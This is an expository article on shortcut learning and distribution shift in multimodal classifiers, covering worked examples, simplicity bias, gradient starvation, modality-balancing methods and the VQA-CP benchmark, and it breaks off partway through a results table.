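# Shortcut learning in multimodal classifiers, and whether causal modelling makes them more robust

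## What a shortcut is and how distribution shift exposes it

A multimodal classifier is a machine learning model that assigns a label to an input containing more than one kind of data, or modality, such as text, images, audio or video. A content filter, for example, may take a social media post as a picture with its caption and label the pair harmful or harmless. Such models learn from labelled examples, and they often learn to rely on a surface cue, an easily detected feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it, such as a particular word in the caption. A decision rule based on such a cue is called a shortcut. It works on data like the training data but fails when the link between cue and label changes.

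Researchers have mostly studied shortcut learning on images alone. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that did well on chest X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to identify the hospital system, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its predictions on the pneumonia rate there. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a remedy based on causal theory, a training method that aims to keep only the cues whose relationship to the label stays the same across data sources. Many variants have followed.

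### From input to label

*What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) gives formulas for a typical image-text classifier. A vision encoder, a neural network already trained on other data, turns the image into a vector $z^{img}$. A text encoder does the same for the caption, giving $z^{text}$. A fusion step combines the two, and a prediction head turns the result into a label. In early fusion, the head receives both vectors joined end to end, $[z^{img}; z^{text}]$. In late fusion, each modality has its own classifier, and a final classifier receives only the class probabilities from those two.

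*A Comparison of Fusion Techniques for Multi-Modal Human Activity Recognition* (2026) uses "early" only for merging raw sensor readings before any encoding, and calls Sharma and Patil's early fusion "late embedding fusion". The text below follows Sharma and Patil's usage.

The choice of fusion limits which cues a classifier can use. Suppose a caption is harmless beside one picture and cruel beside another. Under late fusion, each branch classifies its input without the other modality, and the few probabilities it outputs carry very little information about whether the caption and picture fit together. Early fusion keeps that information, but the head has to be able to use it. A linear head adds an image score to a text score, so swapping one caption for another changes the total by the same amount whatever the picture shows. Only a head or encoder that lets the modalities interact can represent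 the intended rule. A telltale word in the caption requires no interaction, since the text encoder can detect it alone.

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). In the notation of Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, it looks for the classifier $f$ with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

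Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ a penalty for a wrong or low-confidence answer. The formula rewards correct labels however the classifier arrives at them. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the same point with a bird classifier that receives photographs labelled "landbird" or "waterbird" but no information on what makes a bird one or the other. If waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, the background is enough to label most of them correctly.

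The average loss on the training set is a proxy for the expected loss on the distribution the data came from. An environment is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one website or one year. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) gives multimodal examples such as kitchens with different layouts and lighting, a motor running at speeds from 5 to 30 Hz, and opinion videos in different languages. Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. A distribution shift is the difference between the training and test distributions.

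Most benchmarks randomly split one dataset into training and test parts, so the test is in-distribution by construction. The handwritten digits in MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and the dataset's makers shuffled them so that both parts held similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this shuffling makes the training and test data more alike but discards the information about what stays stable from writer to writer. Splitting the shuffled data in two cannot recover that information, because both halves follow the same distribution.

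### The ladder of decision rules

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by where they fail. Most rules that a network could implement do not even fit the training data. Some rules overfit, meaning that they fit the training data but fail on new data from the same distribution. Shortcuts pass an in-distribution test, as does the rule that the designers intended, but only the intended rule also works on out-of-distribution (OOD) data.

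In their toy example, a small network has to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. All three pass an in-distribution test, so the test score cannot show which one the network has learned. When the researchers moved the objects around, accuracy fell to random guessing, which showed that the network had learned location.

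An OOD test exposes only the shortcuts whose cues it changes. Randomising the size of the objects would break the pixel-counting rule but not the location rule. A classifier that passes one OOD test therefore does not depend on the cues that test changed, but it may still depend on others.

What counts as the intended rule depends partly on purpose, as Geirhos and colleagues concede. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* builds on this by defining a correlation as spurious if it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task, even if the correlation is perfect. Arjovsky and colleagues instead call a correlation spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in future as it held in the past. The two definitions usually pick out the same features. The second matters more for robustness, because an irrelevant cue that always kept its link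 to the label would never reduce accuracy.

### A worked example

Suppose an image-text classifier must label posts as harmful or harmless, both labels are equally common, and the classifier can use two cues. The stable cue requires reading the image and text together, and it predicts the correct label 75% of the time in every environment. The surface cue is whether a certain word appears in the caption. It predicts the correct label 85% of the time in the training data, but only 10% of the time after a shift such as a change in slang. Each cue is as accurate on harmful posts as on harmless ones, and the two cues are independent given the label.

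Under these assumptions, Bayes' rule gives the best possible classifier on the training data. It adds up the cues' log-odds, with a plus sign for a cue that points to "harmful" and a minus sign for one that points to "harmless", and predicts "harmful" if the sum is positive and "harmless" if it is negative. The word contributes $\ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73$ and the stable cue $\ln(0.75/0.25) = \ln 3 = 1.10$. Since 1.73 is larger than 1.10, the word always determines the prediction, and the stable cue affects only the classifier's confidence.

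| Word | Stable cue | Share of posts in training | Share of posts after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| right | wrong | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| wrong | right | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| wrong | wrong | 3.75% | 22.5% |

Totalled across the rows, the best rule on the training data scores 85% in-distribution and 10% after the shift. A classifier that used only the stable cue would score 75% before and after the shift. ERM favours the first rule because it scores ten points higher on the training data.

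The shift makes the classifier overconfident as well as less accurate. When both cues agree, the classifier assigns its answer a probability of 94%, and in-distribution about 94% of those answers are correct. After the shift, it still assigns a probability of 94% on such posts, but only a quarter of its answers are correct.

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, an image task with nearly the same numbers. The digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time. Its colour predicts the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time at test. A network trained with ERM on the pooled data reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test, close to the 85% and 10% that a rule using only colour would give.

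Collecting more posts from the same source would not solve this, because it only makes the word more certain to look better than the stable cue. With 100 training posts, the stable cue has about a 4% chance of looking at least as good as the word; with 1,000, that chance is practically nil. Geirhos and colleagues likewise observe that scaling up a dataset by orders of magnitude does not remove shortcut opportunities. Some of them arise from careless collection, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Others reflect facts about the world, since even a flawless sample would show waterbirds mostly near water.

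Adding training data from a different source can help. If a little over 13% of the pooled training posts came from the shifted environment, the word's accuracy on the pool would drop below 75%, and the best rule would use the stable cue instead. Plain ERM would then find the robust rule without causal modelling. But this requires labelled posts from the shifted environment before the shift occurs.

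An in-distribution test set can also reveal a shortcut that its average score hides, if someone knows which cue to suspect. The word rule scores zero on the 15% of training posts where the word misleads. Worst-group accuracy, the score on the group of examples where a model does worst, would show this failure. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports the same pattern in image classifiers trained with ERM. Their accuracy was high on the training and validation data as a whole, but their validation and test accuracy was consistently poor on the minority groups where the cue was of no use. On the training set, the same models often classified even those groups perfectly because they had memorised the examples.

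The stable cue in the example is imperfect, so the word does help on the training data, and ERM relies on it because of the data rather than the optimiser. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that ERM can settle on a shortcut even when the stable cue is always right and the word adds nothing. That failure needs a different explanation, based on how easily a network can extract each cue.

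### Which shifts break a shortcut

A distribution over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ can change in several ways, and a shortcut does not suffer equally from all of them.

The distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, may change while $P(Y \mid X)$, the chance of each label for a given input, stays the same. Liu and colleagues give the example of an object classifier that is trained on photographs and then applied to paintings. In the worked example, a new website might have more posts on which the two cues disagree. The word rule remains the best available whatever the mix of posts, but its accuracy can range from 65%, if the cues always disagree, to 94%, if they always agree.

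The frequency of the labels may change too. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines label shift as a change in $P(Y)$ with $P(X \mid Y)$ fixed. If harmful posts become rare but look the same as before, the rule based on the word is still right 85% of the time for either label, so its overall accuracy does not fall. A classifier adjusted for the new frequencies could do better.

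The collapse to 10% comes from a change in the relation between the cue and the label. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, call this correlation shift and measure it on a scale from 0 to 1. For a feature $z$ that plays no part in causing the label, with distribution $p$ in training and $q$ at test, the measure is

$$D_{cor} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{z}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}\big|p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)\big|$$

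Ye and colleagues write this as an integral, but a sum is enough for a word that is either present or absent. For the word in the example, the result is 0.75. They distinguish this from diversity shift, where the test data contain feature values that never occurred in training, as when a classifier sees paintings for the first time. Because the classifier has no experience of these values, even a rule based on a sound cue may fail.

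The distinction is less clear than the formulas suggest. Suppose the stable cue were always right, a case that Puli and colleagues study. The word rule would then mislabel every post on which the two cues disagree, and an increase in the share of such posts would be enough to make it fail. $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same before and after, so by the textbook definition only the inputs have shifted, yet the link between word and label has reversed. For shortcuts, the relation to watch is therefore the one between the label and the cue that the classifier uses, which can change even when the relation between the label and the whole input does not.

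The more a cue's relation to the label changes between training and deployment, the worse a classifier that relies on it performs. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if in training it carries information about the label beyond what the core feature provides, but in deployment it carries none. The word would fit this definition if its accuracy fell to 50%, and a classifier relying on it would then do no better than chance. At 10%, the word is still highly informative, but it usually indicates the wrong label, so the classifier performs below chance.

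Real distribution shifts rarely involve only one kind of change. Sharma and Patil trained classifiers on each of three misinformation datasets and tested them on the other two. In all six train-test combinations, macro-precision (precision averaged over the classes) was 8 to 36 points lower than for classifiers trained on the target dataset. One dataset consists of AI-generated news, another mixes several sources of falsehood, and the third pairs articles with images, so new kinds of input and broken correlations may both have contributed to the drop. Its size does not show how much of it is due to shortcuts. Measuring that requires changing the suspected cue while keeping the rest of the input the same.

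## Why training settles on the easiest cue and the easiest modality

A classifier can come to rely on a surface cue for two separate reasons. The statistical reason is that the cue may predict the training labels better than the stable cue does, as the word does in the worked example. The other reason is optimisation, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's weights during training. Networks tend to learn simple cues early, and once a network labels most training examples correctly, the signal for learning anything else becomes weak.

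The two causes need different remedies. If the surface cue is the best predictor in the training data, a better optimiser will only make the model learn it sooner, so either the data or the training objective has to change. If an equally accurate stable cue is available, changing the training procedure may be enough. When there are several modalities, optimisation can also leave one almost unused, and researchers have developed separate remedies for that.

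### When the shortcut is the better predictor

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, analyses the statistical cause in a model small enough to solve exactly. The input has two parts, a stable signal and a shortcut, and each either agrees or disagrees with the label. Li measures each part's correlation with the label, which here equals twice its accuracy minus one, so cues that are right 75% and 85% of the time have correlations of 0.5 and 0.7. Li proves that logistic regression with a penalty on large weights follows the shortcut whenever the shortcut's average correlation in training exceeds that of the stable signal.

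Relying on a shortcut can be the better policy even on shifted data, if the shift is mild. In one of Li's simulations, the stable signal has a correlation of 0.55 with the label, and the shortcut has a correlation of 0.80 in training. A classifier that follows the shortcut is right 85% of the time on a test source where the shortcut's correlation is 0.70, but only 35% of the time on a source where it is −0.30. A classifier that follows only the stable signal would be right 77.5% of the time on both.

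When Li makes the stable signal perfect, the classifier instead makes no errors on any test source. Training still gives the shortcut some weight, because it agrees with the label more often than not, but always gives the stable signal more. In experiments with neural networks, however, shortcuts can cause errors even when a fully reliable cue is available.

### Simple cues displace better ones

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Researchers had long cited it to explain why large networks do well on new data from the same distribution. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined "simple" precisely and showed the bias's drawbacks. They measure a cue's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy the cue allows. If one class has values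 above zero and the other below, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate in seven slabs along the axis, the boundary needs six.

Shah and colleagues test which cues a trained network uses by randomising one group of cues at a time. They replace the cues' values in each test example with values from another example, so that they carry no information about the label. The network depends on those cues if accuracy drops to chance, and ignores them if accuracy stays the same. On synthetic data in which every cue predicted the label perfectly, networks depended entirely on the simplest cue, even when there were 249 complex cues and only one simple one.

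The same happened with pictures made by stacking a handwritten digit on a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, and randomising the photographs had no effect on their predictions. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

In these tests the simple cue was at least as accurate as the others, so Shah and colleagues ran another in which it was 95% accurate and several seven-slab cues were 100% accurate. Networks of six sizes still scored only 94% to 95% on test data, and fell to chance when the simple cue was randomised. The same networks reached 100% when the simple cue was absent from training. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not stop the networks from relying on the simple cue. The shortcut lowered accuracy even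 in-distribution, which a purely statistical account cannot explain.

How hard a cue is depends on the network as well as the data. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) measure difficulty by prediction depth. To find an image's prediction depth, they build a nearest-neighbour classifier on the output of each layer and record the layer after which the predicted class no longer changes. An easy image has a low prediction depth because the early layers are enough to classify it.

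Murali and colleagues then trained a network to tell coats from dresses in the lower half of an image. The upper half held a second picture that also predicted the label perfectly. The clothing had a mean prediction depth of 3.9. When the upper half showed aeroplanes and cars, with a depth of 6.8, the network scored 98.95% on test images with the upper half blanked out. When it showed the digits zero and one, with a depth of 2.2, the network scored 50.75% on the same test, which is about chance. The spurious correlation was perfect in both cases, so only the relative difficulty can explain the difference. The pattern is less clear when the spurious cue is a small white patch and the intended cue is a digit. Accuracy without the patch averaged 68.8%, with a standard deviation of 20 points over four runs.

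These experiments use artificial data because "feature" is hard to define on natural images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, give a rigorous definition and a proof, but only for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can do harm even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut, because one group of examples can be more complex for a network than another.

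### How a learned cue weakens the signal for the rest

The loss function accounts for much of this behaviour. Take a classifier with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$ that adds up weighted cues into a score $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j$. Logistic loss converts the score into a probability for the correct label, $p = 1/(1+e^{-y f(x)})$, and charges a penalty of $-\ln p$. The slope of the penalty with respect to the weight on cue $j$ is

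$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial w_j} = -(1-p)\,y\,x_j$$

In a logistic classifier, each example changes the weight on cue $x_j$ in proportion to $(1-p)x_j$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. At the start of training, $p$ is about 0.5, and so is $1-p$. If the model learns an easy cue that raises $p$ to 0.95, $1-p$ falls to 0.05, and the example changes the weights on all other cues only a tenth as much as it did at the start, however informative those cues are. At $p = 0.99$, it changes them a fiftieth as much. In a deep network, a more complicated term replaces $x_j$, but the factor $1-p$ remains.

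The tenfold drop applies only to examples on which the easy cue is right. Where the cue is wrong, $p$ is low and the push grows. Suppose the classifier in the worked example has learned only the word. It gives the correct label a probability of 0.85 on 85% of posts and 0.15 on the rest. The average factor is $0.85 \times 0.15 + 0.15 \times 0.85 = 0.255$, about half the initial 0.5, so the signal for the stable cue is weaker but still substantial. It is weakest when the easy cue is nearly always right, because few counterexamples remain. A large network can also fit those few by memorising them, which removes the remaining signal before the network has learned the stable cue.

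Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. In their analysis, a feature present in every example of a class slows the learning of one present in only some. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, generalised the idea. They give each feature $i$ a strength $s_i$ in the training data and write $z_j^*$ for the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

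$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

Pezeshki and colleagues prove that strengthening one feature weakens the network's final response to another when the two features differ in strength and the training examples mix them. The proof treats the network as linear in its weights, an approximation that holds for very wide networks.

In a small demonstration, a network trained on points in a plane used both axes when a straight line could not quite separate the two classes. When the points were shifted slightly to open a narrow gap between the classes, the network used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and a different optimiser all failed to make it use the vertical axis again.

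As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues propose spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat{y}\rVert^2$, where $\hat{y}$ holds the network's scores for the training examples. Only a large score can bring $p$ close to 1, so the penalty keeps $1-p$ from vanishing. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is rare among men, a version of the penalty with four settings to tune raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

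On Colored MNIST, the penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% without any information about environments. The network had still learned colour. On blank images that showed only the reversed colour, it scored 9.4%, the same as a network trained with ERM, but it was much less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present. This result needs caution because colour is the more accurate cue in that training set, so the best classifier for the training data would follow colour even after learning shape. Pezeshki and colleagues also chose their settings using the test environment, as they did for the methods they compared, and they note that access to it cannot be assumed in general.

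Starvation can also be useful. If the strongest features are reliable, a network that never learns the weaker ones has less opportunity to overfit.

### Failure on easy tasks

The explanations so far apply only when the stable cue is imperfect or harder to learn than the shortcut. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks where neither condition holds. The stable features always determine the label, a straight boundary can separate the classes, and the shortcut is sometimes wrong. Classifiers trained with ERM still rely on the shortcut, for two reasons that Nagarajan and colleagues call skews.

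The geometric skew concerns the size of the weights. A maximum-margin classifier separates all training points by a fixed margin using the smallest possible weights. On real images, these weights grow with the number of examples, probably because a larger sample contains more borderline cases. The shortcut is wrong on only a small group of examples, so small weights on the stable features are enough to separate them. The classifier therefore keeps its weights smallest by using the shortcut for the majority and the stable features for that minority.

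Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed for the minority divided by the size needed for all the examples, using stable features only. For a shortcut that takes the values +1 and −1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that its weight $w_{sp}$ satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{sp} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If $r = 0.04$, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut changes the score by twice the weight, or at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an example with a margin of 1. If $r = 0.9$, the weight is at most 0.11, and the same reversal changes the score by at most 0.22.

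The other skew arises because training stops before the optimiser has removed the shortcut's influence. Nagarajan and colleagues call it statistical because it depends on how often the shortcut is right. At the first step all examples have nearly the same loss, so the gradient for each cue is proportional to the cue's average agreement with the label. A shortcut that is right 90% of the time and wrong 10% of the time has an average agreement of 0.8, so its gradient is 0.8 times that of a perfect cue on the same scale. Later steps reduce the shortcut's relative weight, but only in proportion to $1/\ln t$ after training time $t$. Halving that weight therefore requires roughly squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

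To isolate this effect, they made two copies of every training image, one in which the shortcut agreed with the label and one in which it did not. They then duplicated the copies in which it agreed until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The duplicates added no new points, so the geometry stayed the same, but networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to a change in the shortcut, on both digits and photographs. ERM may therefore also use a shortcut even when the data contain a reliable, easy cue.

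### How often and how early a cue has to predict the label

A network can learn a cue even if it is very rare. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class, then counted how often the same pattern on a test image raised the predicted probability of that class by a set amount. With a pattern of random noise spread over the image, one to three marked examples among 50,000 or more were enough for a clear effect. A cue this rare can hardly improve training accuracy. It also barely changes accuracy on ordinary test images, so a standard test would not reveal it. Weight decay and input noise both reduced the effect.

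The timing matters less than one might expect if the cue learned first suppresses the others. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, using photographs from ten classes, each overlaid with a texture. During early training, the texture matched the object's class with a set probability. They then measured accuracy on images where texture and object pointed to different classes. Accuracy on these images was 30.5% when the texture had matched 10% of the time, which is chance, and 8.8% when it had matched 75% of the time.

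Park and colleagues then trained the same networks further on images in which texture was a strong predictor. After one pass through these data, the 30.5% fell to 4.7%, and after 48 passes every network followed texture completely. The earlier training therefore gave very little protection against the shortcut once it became reliable.

The same thing happens when the encoder is fixed and only a classifier is trained on its output, which is common practice with pretrained models. Averaged over seven representations, accuracy on conflicting images was 56.9% when the texture was uninformative during this last stage and 11.4% when it predicted the label perfectly. Blurring the images did not help when the texture was still a perfect predictor, and accuracy on conflicting images was then 5.6%. These experiments used only images with artificial textures, but they suggest that data for the last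 stage of training need as much scrutiny as data for pretraining.

### Joint networks that lose to one of their parts

In a multimodal network, the easy cue may be in one modality and the stable cue in another. Suppose an audio encoder and an image encoder feed one prediction head, and the audio raises $p$ to 0.95. Because the encoders share a loss, both encoders' training signals fall tenfold, even if the image encoder has learned nothing yet. When a separate classifier is trained on each modality, the audio classifier's progress does not reduce the image classifier's training signal.

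Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, found that a joint network often does worse than its best single modality, even though it could match that modality by setting the weights on the others to zero. They trained networks to recognise 400 human actions in the Kinetics video dataset from video frames, audio and optical flow, which records the motion between frames. Frames alone gave 72.6% accuracy. Adding audio lowered this to 71.4%, adding optical flow to 71.3%, and adding both to 70.0%. Wang and colleagues call their arrangement late fusion, but it is early fusion in the sense used above, because the head receives the encoders' vectors joined into one.

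They traced the loss to overfitting. Compared with the network that saw only frames, the joint network had a lower training error and a higher validation error. Their measure, the overfitting-to-generalisation ratio, compares two points in training:

$$\mathrm{OGR} = \left|\frac{O_{N+n} - O_N}{L^*_N - L^*_{N+n}}\right|$$

$O_N$ is the gap between validation and training loss after $N$ passes through the data, and $L^*_N$ is the loss on new data, estimated on held-out examples. A ratio of 2 means that the gap widened by two units for every unit that the loss on new data fell. Overfitting was worst for audio and least for frames, so no single training schedule suited both.

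Their remedy, Gradient-Blending, gives each modality its own prediction head in addition to the joint one and weights the resulting losses. It takes three steps:

1. Train each modality alone, and the joint network, for a number of passes, and measure each one's improvement on held-out data, $G_i$, and the growth of its overfitting gap, $O_i$.
2. Give the loss of each head a weight proportional to $G_i / O_i^2$, so that twice the overfitting for the same improvement means a quarter of the weight.
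3. Train the whole network on the weighted sum of losses. An "online" version repeats the measurement at intervals.

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, put the problem down to speed. Their greedy learner hypothesis states that a multimodal network comes to rely on whichever modality it can learn from fastest and leaves the others under-trained. They tested it on networks with one branch per modality and connections that pass information between the branches. To see what modality $m_1$ contributes, they take the branch for $m_0$ and replace the information arriving from $m_1$ with its average over the training set. The conditional utilisation rate is the resulting relative loss of accuracy:

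$$u(m_1 \mid m_0) = \frac{A(f_0) - A(f_0')}{A(f_0)}$$

Here $A(f_0)$ is the accuracy of the $m_0$ branch with the connection intact and $A(f_0')$ is its accuracy without it. In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth images, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy when cut off from depth, while the depth branch lost 1% when cut off from colour. The network relied almost entirely on depth. When Wu and colleagues fed the same modality to both branches as a control, the imbalance averaged zero over many training runs. With two different modalities, it consistently favoured one of them, as expected if some modalities are faster to learn from.

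The third account is that chance helps determine which modalities a network learns. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved that a simplified network with one layer per encoder learns only a subset of the modalities well when trained on them jointly. It learns those whose features happen to correlate more with the encoder's random initial weights. The proof assumes that each modality alone is occasionally insufficient to determine the label, so neglecting one reduces accuracy. They also trained a network to classify items from pictures and text. When they froze its image encoder and tested what it had learned, accuracy was zero on some classes, such as "fabric", that a network trained on images alone could sometimes classify correctly.

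The same network can learn too much, as in one of these accounts, and too little, as in the others. If it fits the training data through a modality it learns quickly, including details that do not carry over to new data, little error remains for its other encoders to learn from. The proof by Huang and colleagues does not cover pretrained encoders, which are now common in image-text classifiers. Encoders that stay frozen cannot compete, but the head can still rely more on one of them.

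The two experimental papers show that the size of the problem varies widely by task. The last column gives results for Gradient-Blending in the first three rows and for the balancing method of Wu and colleagues, described below, in the rest.

| Task and modalities | Best single modality | Ordinary joint training | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics actions: frames, audio | 72.6 | 71.4 | 74.7 |
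| Sports videos: frames, audio | 62.7 | 60.2 | 62.8 |
| Sound events: frames, audio | 29.1 | 36.5 | 37.8 |
| Digits: grey copy, coloured copy | 99.1 | 45.3 | 91.0 |
| 3D objects: front view, rear view | 89.3 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
| Hand gestures: colour, depth (from scratch) | 77.6 | 79.8 | 80.2 |
| Hand gestures: colour, depth (pretrained) | 79.0 | 83.2 | 83.8 |

The scores are accuracies in per cent, except for sound events, where Wang and colleagues report mean average precision. Ordinary joint training did worse than the best single modality on three of the seven tasks. On sports videos, the remedy only raised the joint network's accuracy to that of frames alone. The digit task is the only one with a built-in shortcut, and it shows by far the largest failure. The colour of one copy strongly predicts the digit in training but only weakly at test, and the joint network relied on the colour.

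### Slowing or silencing the stronger modality

Gradient modulation acts on the encoders' updates directly. *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (2022) introduced the best-known version, OGM-GE, and *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2024) develops it further. At each training step, the method works as follows:

1. Estimate how well each modality alone predicts the correct labels in the current batch.
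2. Divide one modality's result by the other's. A ratio above 1 marks the stronger modality.
3. Multiply the gradient of the stronger modality's encoder by a coefficient below 1, which gets smaller as the ratio grows. Leave the weaker modality's gradient alone.
4. Update both encoders.

This slows the stronger encoder without amplifying the weaker encoder's gradient at that step. As a result, $p$ rises more slowly and $1-p$ stays large for longer, which gives the weaker encoder more time to learn. Smaller gradients also carry less of the random noise that comes from training on small batches. This noise tends to help networks generalise, so OGM-GE adds noise back. In the 2022 experiments, adding noise back raised accuracy from 59.0% to 61.9% on CREMA-D, a set of acted emotional clips, and from 61.1% to 62.3% on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of actions with characteristic sounds. OGM-GE also did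 better in those experiments than Gradient-Blending and modality dropout, and unlike Gradient-Blending it needs no extra single-modality classifiers.

Modality dropout randomly replaces one modality's vector with zeros or an average for some training examples or steps. The loss then depends only on the remaining modality, so only its encoder receives a gradient. At test time the classifier gets all modalities again. Suppose audio alone lifts $p$ to 0.95 and the image encoder has learned nothing. If the audio is always present, the factor $1-p$ in the image encoder's gradient is 0.05. If dropout removes the audio in a quarter of the steps, $p$ falls to 0.5 in those steps, and the average factor becomes $0.75 \times 0.05 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.1625$, more than three times as large.

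Wu and colleagues tested a variant of this idea for networks with connected branches. Their random version trains one branch without information from the other at randomly chosen steps. Their guided version does this only when one modality has been learning faster than the other by more than a set tolerance. It tracks this by comparing the accumulated size of the updates to each branch with that of the updates to the connections leading into it. On the digit task, ordinary training reached 45.3%, the random version 74.1% and the guided version 91.0%. On 3D objects, the random and guided versions did equally well. On hand gestures, the random version did no better than ordinary training, within the reported variation.

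### Why balance does not ensure robustness

All these methods aim to make a network use every modality, but a network can do that and still rely on unstable cues. For example, a network that classifies posts might rely equally on a slang word in the caption and a website's watermark in the picture. It would score well on any measure of balance, but both cues would stop working if the posts came from a different website and used different slang. The utilisation rate and the overfitting ratio are computed from training and held-out data, so if both datasets contain the same spurious correlation, neither measure can be used to distinguish it from a stable one.

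A modality may also dominate because it is more informative. On Kinetics, audio alone scored 19.7% and frames alone scored 72.6%. Gradient-Blending improved accuracy by preserving this imbalance, giving the audio head a weight of 0.014 and the frames head 0.630. The digit task shows a drawback of balancing the modalities instead. Guided training raised the accuracy of the branch for the grey copy, the stable modality, to 99.2%. But the network's final answer was right only 91.0% of the time, because it averages that branch with the one for the misleading modality.

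Modality dropout has a further weakness when the label depends on how the modalities fit together, as with the caption that is harmless or cruel depending on the picture. Without the picture, the network can at best learn how often similar captions were labelled harmful in the training data. Every training step without the picture therefore trains the network to use that frequency, which is a surface cue.

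## Shortcuts documented in multimodal classifiers, and the tests that expose them

A classifier can pass a random test split by using a shortcut, so researchers have rearranged datasets to break a familiar correlation, edited one modality until the label flips, withheld a modality, and deleted cues that revealed the label. Most of this work concerns images with text.

### Re-splitting the data

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a photograph, such as "What color is the dog?" Researchers mostly treated the task as classification, although the answers could be free text. In the dataset that *VQA* (2015) introduced, 89.32% of the answers are a single word. Ten people answered each question, and a model gets full credit if its answer matches at least three of theirs, so choosing from a list of common answers works well. According to *Learning Answer Embeddings for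 Visual Question Answering* (2018), most models chose from the 1,000 most frequent answers on the original dataset, or about 3,000 on its successor, VQA v2. These lists cover roughly 90% of the examples, and researchers left the rest out of training.

The opening words of a question narrow the likely answers further. A model that always gives the most common training answer for the opening, such as "tennis" after "What sport", scores 32% on VQA v2 without looking at the image. To weaken such cues, VQA v2 pairs every question with two similar images that have different answers. But its training and test questions still come from the same distribution, so any remaining cue helps on both.

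Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged the same data into VQA-CP, short for "changing priors", in three steps:

1. Pool the questions from the original training and validation sets, and group those that share both an opening and an answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go into one group if the answer to both is "white".
2. Assign each group as a whole to training or test, so that no combination of opening and answer occurs in both.
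3. Choose the groups so that the training part still covers the vocabulary of the test part. In version 2, the training questions contain 99% of the content words in the test questions, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover 96% of the test answers.

They then trained and tested models separately on each arrangement. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
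| Most common answer for the opening | 32.1 | 8.8 |
| Question-only network | 43.0 | 16.0 |
| Stacked Attention Networks (SAN) | 52.0 | 25.0 |
| Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling (MCB) | 59.7 | 36.3 |

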